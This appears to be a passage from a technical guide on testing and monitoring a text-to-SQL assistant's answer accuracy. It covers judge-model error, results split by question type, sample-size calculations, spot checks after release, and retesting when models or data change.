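If the judge accepts 95% of right answers ($s = 0.95$) and 16% of wrong ones ($w = 0.16$), an assistant that is right 98% of the time scores about 93%. Around three quarters of the answers the judge rejects are right. If people have labeled enough answers to estimate $s$ and $w$, the tester can calculate the assistant's true accuracy $t$ from its score $a$, using $t = (a-w)/(s-w)$, but small errors in those estimates would still hide a difference between 98% and 99%. It is better to have a program score names and numbers and people review the replies it can't handle.

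### Splitting the results by type

Suppose 80% of the test questions are lookups, of which the assistant gets 98% right, and 20% are aggregate questions, of which it gets 60% right. Its overall score is

$$0.8 \times 98\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 90.4\%$$

The assistant gets two out of five aggregate questions wrong, even though its overall score of 90.4% looks acceptable. In 100 questions, 20 of which are aggregates, it makes 9.6 errors on average, 8 of them on the aggregates. If it got every lookup right, the overall score would rise to 92% with no improvement on aggregate questions. If half the questions people asked were aggregates, the same assistant would score 79%.

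The tester should report results separately for lookups, counts, totals, averages and superlatives. Separating superlatives about single records from those about groups also helps, because an assistant can fail on "Which outage was longest?" and "Which pump had the most downtime?" for different reasons.

The site should also score answers about the planted records separately. Difficult cases are far more common in these tests than in daily use, so a 20% failure rate on them doesn't mean that 20% of everyday answers are wrong. The site should treat each failure as a fault to fix, then estimate the everyday error rate from a random sample of questions people actually ask. Before release, it can draw that sample from questions people have sent to analysts.

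### How many questions are enough

If the true error rate is $e$, the chance that an assistant answers $n$ independent questions without a mistake is $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 5%, the chance of 59 right answers in a row is $0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%$. So if the assistant gets all 59 right, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. To show that it is below 1% takes 299 questions without an error. A few errors don't make this impossible, but they raise the number of questions:

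| Errors found | Questions needed to show a rate below 5% | Questions needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the number of questions in advance, because adding questions after each error until the result looks good enough invalidates the confidence level.

These numbers apply to each question type separately. If only 12 of the 59 questions are superlatives and the assistant gets them all right, its error rate on superlatives could still be as high as 22%. The numbers also hold only if the questions are independent and represent what people will ask. One template can produce 36 questions from three pumps and 12 months, but if the assistant uses the wrong column for one of them, it will probably use it for all 36. Twenty templates with three questions each are therefore a better test than one template with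 sixty.

Once a builder has used a set of questions to fix the assistant, a perfect score on that set no longer shows that the error rate is low. The final test has to use questions that played no part in the fixes.

Most sites will find 299 questions of each type too many, but they can start with the few types that lead to expensive decisions. In the earlier pump overhaul example, a $40 check that always found the error was worth doing unless the error rate was below one in 150. Showing that the check was no longer needed would take about 450 answers without an error. Checking each of those rankings may well be cheaper than running that test.

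### Monitoring without a reference answer

After release, people ask questions whose answers nobody has computed. Arif and Singh (2026), in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*, propose a judge model that receives only the user's question, the assistant's rewording of it and the SQL. The judge gives up to 5 points for applying the right filters and up to 5 for its overall verdict. The software converts the total to a score out of 100, then multiplies it by 1, 0.8 or 0.5 depending on the judge's confidence. A person reviews answers that score below 75, starting with those below 50.

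This kind of monitoring uses little enough compute to run on every answer, but the score alone doesn't always show the verdict or how confident the judge was. A query with the right filters gets 50 if the judge confidently marks it "incorrect" or marks it "correct" but is very unsure. The site should store the verdict and the confidence separately and review the confident "incorrect" verdicts first.

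The judge can also miss faults that require knowledge of the tables. The query that adds up `duration_min`, the repair time, instead of `downtime_min` could easily get 100 points, because the column's name fits the question. The system treats a limit of 1,000 rows or more as a harmless safety measure, although such a limit can leave records out of a total. Arif and Singh report average scores of 82 to 91 for three assistants, but they don't report how often the judge agrees with people, so readers can't treat the scores as accuracy rates.

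A site also needs an analyst to check a random sample of the assistant's answers by working each one out independently, including answers that drew no complaints and passed every automatic check. Suppose the analyst checks 20 answers to aggregate and superlative questions each week, and the site investigates whenever at least two are wrong. If the normal error rate is 2%, this causes a false alarm in about 6% of weeks. If the rate rises to 10%, the site has a 61% chance of noticing within one week and an 85% chance within two.

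Questions about past periods make a useful daily check, because the total downtime for March should stay the same once the March records are complete. Every night, the assistant can answer a fixed set of such questions, and a program can compare the answers with the stored ones. If the March total changes, somebody has corrected a record, changed a definition or changed the assistant. Having the assistant answer the same questions from a frozen copy of the log helps the site find out which, because the records in that copy don't change.

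The site can also track how often the assistant declines, returns zero, hits a row limit or uses only some of the records that match the question. A sudden change in any of these rates is a reason to check a larger sample, although none of them is an error rate.

### When to test again

The site should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the definitions, the table structure or a tool's limits. It should also retest when the data changes enough to require it, for example when a new status code appears or the log outgrows a row limit. The nightly questions can catch changes outside the site's control, such as an unannounced change by the company that hosts the model.

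Before a new model replaces an old one, both should answer the same questions. Suppose that on 300 questions the new model corrects 12 wrong answers but gets 8 wrong that the old model got right. The net gain of four could easily be due to chance, because if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven among 20 changed results would occur about half the time. The site should review the eight new errors before switching, especially if several involve the same measure, because people there may already rely on the old model's correct answers.

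Changing the reference answers or the judge also changes the score. A correction to BIRD's development questions in September 2023 raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15% and ChatGPT's from 37.22% to 42.24%, with no change to either model. XLANG Lab warns that scores on its leaderboard can change as it corrects the evaluation. A site that corrects its reference answers should rescore the old assistant's replies before comparing its score with a new assistant's.

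Pei and colleagues require a new judge model to pass a fresh comparison with human verdicts before it replaces the old one. A site can run this comparison on a few hundred answers that people have already marked. Without it, a rise in the monthly score could mean either that the assistant improved or that the new judge accepts more wrong answers.
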